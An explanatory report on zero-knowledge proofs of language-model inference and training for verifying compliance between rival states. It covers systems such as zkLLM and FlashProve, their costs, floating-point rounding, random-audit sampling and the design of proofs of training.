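The need for a trusted set-up is a less serious obstacle between rivals than it may seem, because many parties can generate the secret numbers together. Each contributes a share, and a forger would need every share. If both states take part and each destroys its own share, each can be confident that the other cannot forge proofs. With Groth16, however, they would have to repeat the set-up whenever a laboratory changed its model's architecture.

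Quantum computers are a stronger reason to prefer hash-based systems. A large enough one could solve the discrete logarithm problem and let a prover open an elliptic-curve commitment with false values. Cryptographers expect hash functions to resist quantum attacks much better. A quantum computer still couldn't extract the weights from a Pedersen commitment, because the random multiple hides them from any computer, however powerful.

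A zkVM requires the least human work because the developer writes an ordinary program, and the zkVM proves that a processor carried out each instruction correctly. But for every multiplication, the proof must also cover fetching the instruction and accessing memory, and it can't use the shortcut for whole matrix products. This makes a zkVM a poor choice for a large model's forward pass, but better suited to smaller tasks around the model, such as marking the answers in a safety test.

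*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared six proof systems, including Groth16, Winterfell, Plonky2 and a specialised system based on sumcheck, on simple neural networks. It argued for a prover built specifically for machine learning. Later developers of proofs for language models have largely built such provers, and both zkGPT and DeepProve combine sumcheck with lookup arguments.

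## How large a model's outputs can be proved today, and at what cost?

By the end of 2026, a single Nvidia H100 chip could prove the outputs of a language model with 400 billion parameters. The proof took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, and the prompt and reply together could be no longer than 1,024 tokens. Earlier results are hard to compare with this one because some cover a whole model and others a single layer, and because per-token figures depend heavily on how the developers counted tokens.

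### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

Early systems proved outputs of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has little more than 100 million parameters. In 2024, a compiler called ZKML took more than an hour to prove one forward pass of a small GPT-2. A year later, Qu and colleagues cut the time to less than 25 seconds with zkGPT.

Sun and colleagues had already run zkLLM on a much larger model in 2024, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, using one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. *DiFR* (2025), a paper about ways to check a model's outputs with less computation, cites 986 seconds for committing to the weights and 803 seconds for proving a forward pass. It also repeats an extrapolation to an answer of 2,000 tokens, which gives about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. Both totals are far too high, because the prover commits to the weights only once and doesn't need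 a separate proof for every token.

One proof can cover a model's whole reply, even though the model writes it one token at a time, because a computer can process the prompt and the finished reply together in a single forward pass. Engineers call this kind of pass over existing text prefill. A language model scores each token using only the tokens before it, so the pass gives the same scores at every position as the original generation did, apart from rounding. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris.", one pass over the whole text shows that "Paris" had the highest score after "is" and that the full stop had the highest score after "Paris".

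zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a text of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.5 tokens per second. The extrapolation instead uses a rate of one token every 13 minutes, as if the 803 seconds covered only a single token.

Other "per token" figures need the same care. *DiFR* gives about 2,646 seconds per token for a 2025 general-purpose compiler applied to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch, a compiler from the company Polyhedra, applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core. The zkPyTorch preprint doesn't describe the experimental set-up, so readers can't use it to find out how long the text was or to repeat the measurement.

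It is also easy to mistake the time needed to prove part of a model for the time needed to prove all of it. In NanoZK, Wang makes a separate proof for each layer. The verifier needs all of these proofs and the links between them, so a fast proof of one layer is little indication of the time and computation needed to prove a complete reply. Gailly and colleagues say DeepProve, by contrast, proves every layer of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, from converting tokens into numbers to choosing the next token.

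The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. According to noze, Attestable's own benchmark shows 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. Attestable calls this an alpha result, and by mid-August it had published nothing that outsiders could re-run.

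The figure of 53 tokens per second is plausible, though. If each token passes through all 31 billion parameters, that speed means about 1.6 trillion parameter uses per second. By the same calculation, FlashProve, which Anthropic released with its code three months later, reaches about 1.9 trillion. The comparison is rough because the two developers may count tokens differently.

Before FlashProve, an open-source system called VerInf had also proved a forward pass of a 400-billion-parameter model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Proving the pass over 1,000 tokens took about 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof. Checking the proof took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, so VerInf lacked the succinctness that would let a rival check many proofs with little computation.

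| System | Model and parameters | Proving time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | Over an hour | One forward pass |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | Under 25 seconds | One output token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 | A forward pass over 2,048 tokens |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token on one core | Length of text not described |
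| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours on one DGX Spark | A forward pass over 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second on one H100 | The company's own alpha benchmark |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 223 seconds on one H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each |

FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token than VerInf, but much of this speed-up comes from running on an H100, which is far more powerful than VerInf's DGX Spark. Comparing FlashProve with zkLLM gives a better idea of the progress since 2024, because both ran on a single data-centre chip and the models used a similar number of parameters per token. FlashProve handled about 43 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM, though part of that gain comes from its newer chip.

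### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, which develops zero-knowledge proofs for blockchains. A Chinese summary of the technical report, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), describes two phases.

In the first phase, the provider spends about 39 minutes encoding the model's weights and computing a commitment to them. Anyone who wants to check proofs downloads about 6 megabytes once, including the commitment. One commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, so the preparation time averages less than a thousandth of a second per request.

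The second phase begins after the user has received a reply. Separate hardware runs the model again on the recorded text and logs every matrix product, rounding and nonlinear function. It then proves that these calculations used the committed weights and produced the recorded output. Like zkLLM, FlashProve hides the weights and the intermediate results but not the architecture.

FlashProve's proof system combines sumcheck with hash-based commitments, so it should resist quantum computers. Each proof involves about 2,000 sumchecks and uses the hash function BLAKE2, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

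Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which reduces the work FlashProve has to do. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every token goes through one shared expert and one of 128 others, chosen by the router. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the proving work grows with the roughly 17 billion parameters each token uses rather than all 400 billion.

The proof shows that the router chose the correct expert, as well as that the expert's arithmetic is right. Otherwise, this shortcut would let a cheating prover send a token to whichever expert gave the output it wanted. The proof keeps the router's choice hidden, because a rival could learn something about the model from which experts were chosen.

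Memory was a second obstacle, because the weights take up about 232 gigabytes and the H100 has only 80. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host computer's main memory and loads them onto the chip one segment at a time. It needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory. In principle, a laboratory could prove a larger model's outputs on the same chip by adding main memory, though each proof would take longer.

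FlashProve also handles requests in batches, which share the work of tying a proof to the committed weights. One request alone takes about 58 seconds, but 24 together take about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each. In figures collected by Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, throughput rises only from 111 tokens per second with 24 requests to 123 with 64, and Anthropic warns that batches of 64 are unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

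### What the 110 tokens per second count

The headline figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. Each request has 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 24 requests has 24,576 tokens, and dividing that by 223 seconds gives 110.

In the main test, however, each proof checked only one output token, the one directly after the prompt. A batch of 24 therefore established the origin of 24 output tokens in almost four minutes, about a thousandth of what a rate of 110 output tokens per second would give.

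Anthropic also ran a test that checked every token of the reply. 孙 reports that this made no measurable difference to the proving time, which makes sense because the forward pass already produces scores for every position. FlashProve proved about 39.1 checked reply tokens per second, which is the more useful figure for judging how fast it can prove actual answers. By that count, replies made up a little over a third of the text, or about 360 tokens per request.

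The overhead also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Per chip, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM's prefill of the same requests. At the heaviest load tested, when vLLM used its chips most efficiently, proving took about 94 times as long.

Prefill takes less chip time per token than writing a reply, because the chip processes many tokens at once instead of one by one. The overhead should therefore be lower than 72 times when compared with the total chip time needed to serve long replies. Still, a provider that wanted to prove everything would need dozens of chips making proofs for every chip serving users.

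Serving and proving both take more work as the number of active parameters grows, so the ratio between them might stay similar for other models, though the speed would change. Llama 3.1 405B is close to Maverick in total size, but it is dense, so each token uses about 24 times as many parameters. If proving time grew in proportion, FlashProve would manage only four to five tokens per second on one H100.

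Proving is already fast enough for some uses. Proving a model's answers to a safety test of 1,000 short questions would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, not counting the proof that the answers were marked correctly. Anthropic also proposes proofs of unsuccessful attempts, for example that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. At 110 tokens per second, such a proof would take about two and a half hours if the attempt could be divided into requests that fit the window.

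Checking a proof takes very little computation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking an 18.78-megabyte proof takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one. Because the extra threads barely help with a single proof, a government with many proofs should give each thread its own. If the threads don't slow one another down, 24 of them could check 1,000 proofs in about 15 minutes this way, compared with 4.7 hours if all 24 worked on one proof at a time.

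### Short texts, fixed choices and whole numbers

The limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most serious uses of a current model. A single long document exceeds it, and an AI agent that works for hours on a software project produces far more text. Attention compares tokens with one another, so a window 16 times as long requires about 256 times as many comparisons, while the computation in the rest of the model grows only 16-fold. Attestable gives its own limit as 16,000 tokens.

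The test also assumed that the model always picks the token with the highest score. Chat services usually draw the next token at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A proof for such a service would have to cover the draw, and the two sides would need to fix the random numbers beforehand. Otherwise, the prover could try many draws and keep the reply it preferred.

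In the test, FlashProve used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted it to whole-number arithmetic, while the vLLM baseline used 8-bit floating-point numbers. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens when the highest scores are almost equal, and then an honest provider cannot prove the reply it sent.

FlashProve produces its proof after the reply, so it can't stop a user from receiving a manipulated answer. This is a serious drawback for a company with a compromised server. It matters less to a state checking a rival's compliance, because the state mainly wants to find violations and can wait a few hours for the evidence.

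### What Anthropic proved in Lean

Cryptographic software can be insecure even when the mathematics behind it is right. The risk was greater here because Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work, and its choices may be hard for people to audit (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The team therefore stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. About 95 percent of the published repository is Lean code, according to 杨.

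The Lean proofs establish completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so there is a faster one in C++ for everyday use, which agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. Agreement on tests is weaker evidence than a theorem, because an attacker would look for an unusual input that the tests missed. Two states could reduce this risk by also running the Lean verifier on a random selection of proofs and on any that led to a dispute.

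FlashProve exists in three versions: the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the intended system, so someone has to compare them with the paper. This is much less work than reading the proofs, and Anthropic supplies an interactive tool to help.

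No one has formally verified the program that makes the proofs, which is mainly a problem for the state that runs it. Soundness has to hold against any prover, including a malicious one, so a faulty proving program can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. But the zero-knowledge guarantee holds only for a prover that follows the protocol. If a programming error made the random numbers predictable, for instance, the proofs could leak information about the weights while still passing every check. A state with valuable weights would want to audit the proving program or write its own.

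### Auditing a share of the requests

A provider can avoid most of the added computation by proving only a random sample of its replies. Proving one in 1,000 adds about 7 percent to the chip time for prefill at an overhead of 72 times, and about 9 percent at 94 times.

Suppose a state has agreed to serve only models that passed a safety test, but secretly uses another model for a share *f* of its requests. If the verifier picks *n* requests at random, the probability that it misses all the violations is

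(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 percent of the requests used another model, the chance that 1,000 audits would all miss it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The probability depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the size of the service. To reach this level of certainty, a service with a million requests a day would have to prove one in 1,000, and a service with a billion would have to prove one in a million. Both would produce 1,000 proofs, which would take about 2.6 hours on one H100.

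The following table shows how many audits give a 99 percent chance of detecting at least one violation. The times and sizes follow from FlashProve's results for batches of 24.

| Share of requests using another model | Audits needed | Proving time on one H100 | Total size of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 7 minutes | 0.8 gigabytes |
| 1% | 459 | 71 minutes | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 12 hours | 86 gigabytes |
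| 0.01% | 46,050 | 5 days | 865 gigabytes |

These numbers hold only if the prover can't influence which requests the verifier examines. The order of steps is therefore essential:

1. The prover publishes a Merkle root of all the requests and replies of, say, the past day.
2. The verifier picks entries at random and tells the prover which ones.
3. The prover opens those entries and supplies a proof for each.

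If the prover knew which requests were selected for proof before it answered them, it could run the declared model on those and another model on the rest. If it learned the selection after answering but before committing to the record, it could run the declared model on the selected requests and record the new replies instead. The proofs would then be valid, but for replies that no user received.

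In this example, the verifier must supply fresh random numbers for the selection after it has received the Merkle root. If the selection were derived from a hash of the root instead, as in the Fiat-Shamir method, the prover could retry with slightly altered records until the selection missed every violation. This would take about 23,000 attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer.

The verifier must also treat a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise, a prover that sent 1 percent of requests to another model could blame hardware faults for the 10 or so proofs it would fail to produce in 1,000 audits. But if rounding differences made 2 percent of honest replies impossible to prove, the two sides would have to tolerate at least that rate of failure, and a few extra violations would be much harder to notice.

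Sampling works poorly against rare violations. Suppose a state used a forbidden model for only 100 requests, perhaps for a single weapons project. The verifier would have to audit about 4.5 percent of all requests to have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of those 100. This would more than quadruple the chip time for prefill. The prover could also hide its violations in requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which FlashProve can't prove, or leave them out of the record. A commercial customer could notice such an omission by looking for its own request in the record. A rival government can't make this check, because the users are the other state's own citizens, companies and agencies.

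The audits would also show a rival some of those users' texts. FlashProve hides the weights, but its verifier needs the prompt and the reply, so 1,000 audits would reveal 1,000 real exchanges. The prover could keep the text secret by proving only that it matches an entry under the Merkle root. That would take more computation, because the prover would also have to prove the hash computations, and the rival would learn only that the committed model had produced some reply in the record.

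## Do the proofs cover the arithmetic that real chips perform?

The proofs mostly don't cover the arithmetic that real chips perform. zkLLM, FlashProve and *Sable* prove statements about whole numbers, while AI chips usually compute with floating-point numbers and round after almost every addition. The difference hardly matters for some claims about a model's outputs, but it matters a great deal for training, because rounding errors change the weights and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

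### BF16, FP32 and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. BF16, which *ZipServ* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for running language models, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. Its value is

(−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup> × 1.mantissa

For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so its sign is 0, its exponent is 129 and its mantissa is 1010000 in binary. FP32 has the same range of exponents but a mantissa of 23 bits.

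Both formats have a fixed number of digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. In FP32 the nearest neighbours of 100,000,000 are 8 away, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the additions are grouped. In a matrix product, a chip typically multiplies BF16 numbers and adds up the products in FP32. The product of two BF16 numbers almost always fits into FP32 exactly, so the rounding happens almost entirely in the additions. One entry of a large matrix product can require 16,384 additions. The chip splits them among many parallel units, and splitting them differently gives slightly different results.

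### Why exact checks reject honest results

Freivalds' check and sumcheck both test whether an equation holds exactly, and a rounded matrix product generally doesn't satisfy it. Suppose *A* is the row (100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000) and *B* is a column of three 1s. The exact product is 1, but a chip that adds from left to right in FP32 gets *C* = 0. Freivalds' check picks a random number *r* and compares *A*(*Br*), which is *r*, with *Cr*, which is 0. The verifier rejects the result even though the chip rounded correctly.

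Allowing a small mismatch doesn't help, because multiplication in a finite field doesn't keep small errors small. Sumcheck compares the two sides at a random point, where each entry of *C* has its own random multiplier. An error of 1 in a single entry can become any number, so the verifier can't tell honest rounding from fraud. Running Freivalds' check in floating-point arithmetic also fails because, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* involve additions in different orders, so they can differ even when *C* is exactly what the chip should have produced.

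The prover could also scale every floating-point number up to an exact integer. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a 31-bit field, which is too small for these integers, and they put the overhead at about 121 times per operation. The prover would still have to show how the exact product became the chip's rounded one, and the researchers regard the long chain of FP32 roundings between the two as an open problem.

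### Proving an integer version of the model

Existing systems avoid the difficulty by replacing the model with an integer version. If the provider also serves its users with this version, the proof covers the same computation that produced the reply. *Sable* takes this approach, using an integer function whose inputs determine every rounding.

*Sable*'s integer versions of models lose some accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version ranks the same next token first as the BF16 version at only 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity is 8.3 percent higher. The effect on useful work may be smaller, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of BF16 on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

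*Sable* also reports that FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single disagreement can change the rest of the reply. If disagreements were independent, even the lower rate would leave fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens unchanged. FlashProve's optional check of every token in a stored reply tolerates some mismatches because it does not require each token to be the top-scoring one.

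Between rival states, the gap matters most when a state tests one version of a model for safety and deploys another. Suppose the states agree on a maximum score in a test of dangerous abilities. A slightly weaker integer version might score below the limit while the BF16 version that the state deploys exceeds it. The agreement would have to require the same integer version for both testing and deployment, or set the limit low enough to allow for the difference.

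A poor conversion can also ruin a model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) tested conversions of nine language models. Using tables with 65,536 entries for the nonlinear functions barely harmed the smaller GPT-2 models but raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B about 1,500-fold. The damage came from the table for the inverse square root in normalisation. At one point in the model, the function's inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so the table's entries were almost one unit apart and 66 percent of the inputs fell on the entry for zero. Using a 24-bit table for this function alone brought the perplexity back to within about 0.2 percent of the baseline. A good result on a smaller model may not carry over to a larger one, so a rival should want evidence that the particular integer model works.

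Rounding errors matter more in training than in inference. In inference, every reply starts from the same committed weights, so a rounding error in one reply doesn't affect the next. In training, rerunning a floating-point step in integers would give slightly different weights, and the next step would start from those. After thousands of steps, the rerun would produce a different model. A compute limit doesn't depend on how a chip rounds, but the proof still has to end at the weights the state committed to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore accept integer substitutes for inference but not for training.

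A laboratory could instead train in integers from the start. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. As long as the totals fit in 32 bits, the sums are exact in any order, and Freivalds' check works directly. But according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier model had used this method for its whole pre-training as of June 2026. If an agreement required integer training, laboratories would have to change how they train, with unknown effects on the quality of their models.

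### Writing the rounding rules as constraints

The alternative for training is to prove the floating-point computation itself. The circuit represents each number by its sign, exponent and mantissa, all whole numbers. To multiply two numbers, it multiplies their mantissas and adds their exponents. To add two numbers, it shifts their mantissas to a common exponent, adds them and rounds the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a multiplication takes 30 to 50 constraints and an addition 40 to 60. They use 90 for the pair but think it could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

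This adds up quickly. One of the matrix products in each layer of Llama 3.1 405B computes the queries for attention. For a batch of 2,048 tokens, checking it in full takes

2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^13 constraints

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a chip can prove a million constraints per second. At that rate, 1,024 chips would need about 14 hours for this one matrix product. Checking every matrix product in a training step would take 5.5 × 10^18 constraints, or about 170 years on the same chips. The researchers' training design therefore checks only a random sample of the entries.

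Activation functions need far fewer constraints. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the chip's output for every input, and a lookup takes about 15 constraints.

Yoon and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that floating-point proofs are slow and memory-intensive. They estimate that proving the main matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, for one token, would take 33.87 hours in floating-point arithmetic, compared with 95 seconds in integer arithmetic. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days in floating point. The floating-point proof also needed 73 to 139 times as much memory as the integer proof. The ratio of nearly 1,300 between the two times is only approximate, because the floating-point time is extrapolated from eight columns of each matrix and the two measurements used different proof systems. Still, their estimate implies a rate of about 2,300 multiply-and-add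 operations per second, and the assumptions of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues imply about 11,000 per chip. Both rates are far too low to check a large model in full.

The estimate of 90 constraints also assumes that the chip rounds to the nearest number after each addition, as the standard for floating-point arithmetic prescribes. Real AI chips don't quite do this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total at once. The chip shifts them all to the largest exponent, cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds the rest as integers. Other chips use different windows or group the additions differently.

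A circuit that followed the textbook rules would therefore reject some genuine results from an A100. The constraints have to match the exact chip model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a general method for doing this as an open problem. This could be difficult between rivals, since a state that uses domestic chips may not want to disclose exactly how they add.

### Accepting a small error

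A proof system could also work directly with approximate numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) replaces the finite field with real or complex numbers, where the difference between two values has a meaningful size. In each round, the verifier accepts if the two sides of the equation differ by at most a tolerance δ. It should almost certainly reject if the prover's original claim is wrong by more than a larger amount Δ.

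For a sum with *v* variables, each of degree at most *d*, the probability that such a false claim passes is at most

*vd*/|*S*| + 2<sup>*v*</sup> × ((*v* + 1)δ/Δ)<sup>1/*c*</sup>

Here |*S*| is the number of possible random challenges, and *c* is about 2*d* for complex numbers. The term *vd*/|*S*| also appears in ordinary sumcheck. The rest of the formula covers a new way to cheat that approximate numbers allow. A prover can shrink its error a little in every round until the error is within the tolerance, instead of waiting for one lucky challenge.

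The protocol needs a lot of precision to prevent this. For the inner product of two lists of about a billion numbers, Bitan and colleagues calculate that Δ must be 2^111 times δ for the verifier to catch a false claim even half the time. Reducing the chance that a false claim passes to below one in a billion takes a factor of 2^227. FP32 has only 24 significant bits. If the tolerance were wide enough to admit an FP32 result, Δ would be too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful. The prover would have to recompute the sum with much higher precision, then show separately that the chip's result is close to the precise one.

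Gradual cheating also makes the protocol a poor fit for the Fiat-Shamir method. Even with a factor of 2^227, the paper's bound allows the prover a chance of about one in seven in each round, so retrying would take little computation. Two governments would do better to keep the protocol interactive.

Bitan and colleagues didn't extend their protocol to computations with many layers. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) handles such computations by adapting GKR, and includes a zero-knowledge version. Its protocol works with a number of extra bits that grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In the zero-knowledge version, the data the two sides exchange grows almost in proportion to the size of the secret input, which for a proof about a large model would include hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

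Both papers are theoretical. The circuits in the newer one contain only additions and multiplications, so softmax would need a polynomial approximation. Their guarantee is also weaker than a training proof needs. Das and colleagues prove only that an output is close to the exact mathematical result, so a developer could choose among many slightly different weight files that meet that condition.

### Getting the same bits twice

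Proofs of a chip's actual arithmetic usually depend on replaying the computation. In the training design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a laboratory commits to intermediate results during the run and recomputes a step later if the verifier asks about it. Each commitment is a hash, so changing one bit of the data changes it completely. If the rerun rounds one addition differently, an honest laboratory may be unable to match its own commitments. The run therefore has to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same bits.

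Some AI results appear random only because the conditions that determine them weren't recorded. Cankaya ran language models repeatedly with the same inputs, chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips, and got bit-identical results without turning on a deterministic mode. Changing the number of requests in a batch often changed the results, because the software then divided up the sums differently, but the content of the other requests had no effect. To allow inference to be replayed, the operator could therefore record the fixed settings and one extra number per forward pass, the batch size.

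True non-determinism arises when parallel units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In Cankaya's tests, this happened only in certain programs for models with integer weights. It is more common in training, where many units contribute to the same gradient during backpropagation through attention.

A verifier may not need the same chips for a replay. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every bit of a forward pass through the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and modelled several generations of Nvidia chips. Such a program would help a state that can't buy the chips its rival uses or doesn't trust them. But whoever runs the replay needs the weights, so replay alone can't replace a zero-knowledge proof.

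Faulty hardware also limits determinism. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at about 10 million chip-hours, would contain 100 to 1,000 errors that a replay would not reproduce. The two states would need a rule for handling these errors that didn't give a cheater an excuse.

### What determinism costs

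Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips and found that the overhead of deterministic training depended heavily on the length of the training texts.

| Length of text | Normal step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 milliseconds | 540.3 milliseconds | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 milliseconds | 1,038.0 milliseconds | 3.9% |
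| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 milliseconds | 1,222.0 milliseconds | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time came from backpropagation through attention, which on its own took 23 to 82 percent longer because the parallel units had to wait for their turn to add.

Communication between chips can be a bigger problem. When a laboratory splits each matrix among the chips in a server, the chips must repeatedly add up their partial results. For transfers above 128 megabytes, the only deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found lost 64 or 89 percent of the bandwidth. They think the better setting could add 6 to 10 percent to the time a training step takes, or much less if the chips can compute while they wait, but they haven't tested this estimate on a full run. Other common ways of dividing the work were deterministic with almost no loss of speed.

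The slowdown from making attention deterministic has since shrunk. *DASH* (2026) reports speeding up the deterministic backward pass by a factor of up to 1.28 by scheduling the additions better. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need to do the additions in a fixed order. The program calculates in advance how large each gradient can get and sets a common scale. Each unit rounds its contribution to an integer on that scale, and the integers add up to the same total in any order.

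On eight workloads modelled on real language models, Achanta's deterministic backward pass was 5 percent faster than the fastest non-deterministic program, but it was about 3 percent slower on another set of tests. The time for a whole training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was within 0.5 percent of normal, and three separate runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. These tests used a single H100, so they did not measure any slowdown from communication between chips.

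For serving, developers can also write programs whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an early version gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model with an overhead of about 61.5 percent, which a later version cut to about 34 percent. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 percent for the same approach, and notes that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its V4 models. A system called LLM-42 reduces the overhead by making only selected requests deterministic, but this wouldn't suit random audits, because the verifier chooses the requests afterwards and the provider must be able to reproduce any of them. Recording the batch size would add less overhead.

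## Can a training run be proved one step at a time?

In principle, a laboratory can prove every step of a training run and combine the results into one short proof. Researchers have built systems that do this for networks of about 10 million parameters, and others have proved single fine-tuning steps for language models of up to 13 billion. Xia and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of existing systems includes no proof of a large language model's pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The existing systems also avoid the floating-point problem, rather than solve it, by proving a version of training that uses whole numbers.

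### What the prover claims

As Liang, Guo and colleagues explain in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proof of training that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2023 shows that a committed model came from running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset. In symbols, every step has to satisfy

(*w*<sub>t+1</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>) = Step(*w*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>, *b*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights after *t* steps, *s*<sub>t</sub> for any values the optimiser stores between steps, and *b*<sub>t</sub> for the batch of text. The prover shows that it knows values satisfying this equation at every step, that the batches come from the committed dataset, and that the final weights match the published commitment to the finished model. The verifier sees the commitments and the rule Step, but not the weights or the text.

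The proof must also cover where the starting weights came from. Otherwise a state could train a model in secret, commit to the result as its "initial" weights, and prove a short, harmless run from there. The two sides can prevent this by generating a random number together and having the prover show that it derived the initial weights from that number.

The rule Step isn't secret. In zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, both sides agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimiser and the learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights.

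### What one step adds to the proof

A model with a single weight is enough to show the main parts of a step. Suppose the model predicts *w* × *x*, its weight *w* is 3, and for an input *x* of 2 the correct answer *y* is 10. In the forward pass, the model predicts 6, which is 4 too low. In the backward pass, the computer works out the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. If the error is half the square of the difference, the gradient is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 1/8, the optimiser raises the weight by 1, to 4. The prover has to satisfy three equations, where *p* is the prediction, *g* the gradient and *w*′ the new weight:

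*p* = *wx*, *g* = (*p* − *y*)*x* and 8*w*′ = 8*w* − *g*

The next step on the same example would raise the weight to 4.5, which isn't a whole number. The prover therefore scales its numbers, as in a proof of inference, and the two sides must agree on how to round after each update.

For a language model, each step adds five things to the proof:

1. **The batch.** The prover shows that the text belongs to the committed dataset, using its Merkle root.
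2. **The forward pass.** This works as in a proof of inference, except that the prover also has to show how badly the model predicted the text.
3. **The backward pass.** For every matrix product *Y* = *XW* in the forward pass, backpropagation needs two more. If *G* is the gradient for *Y*, then *GW*<sup>T</sup> is the gradient for the layer's inputs and *X*<sup>T</sup>*G* is the gradient for its weights (the T means that rows and columns change places). The prover can use sumcheck for all three. It must also show how the gradients pass through the nonlinear functions.
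4. **The optimiser update.** Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight and divides one by the square root of the other. In a model with 405 billion parameters, that means 405 billion square roots and divisions per step, and about 1.2 trillion new numbers to commit to.
5. **The link to the previous step.** The prover shows that the step began with exactly the weights and averages that the previous one produced. Without this link, it could take valid steps from different runs and present them as one, which Baker and colleagues call a "glue-ing" attack.

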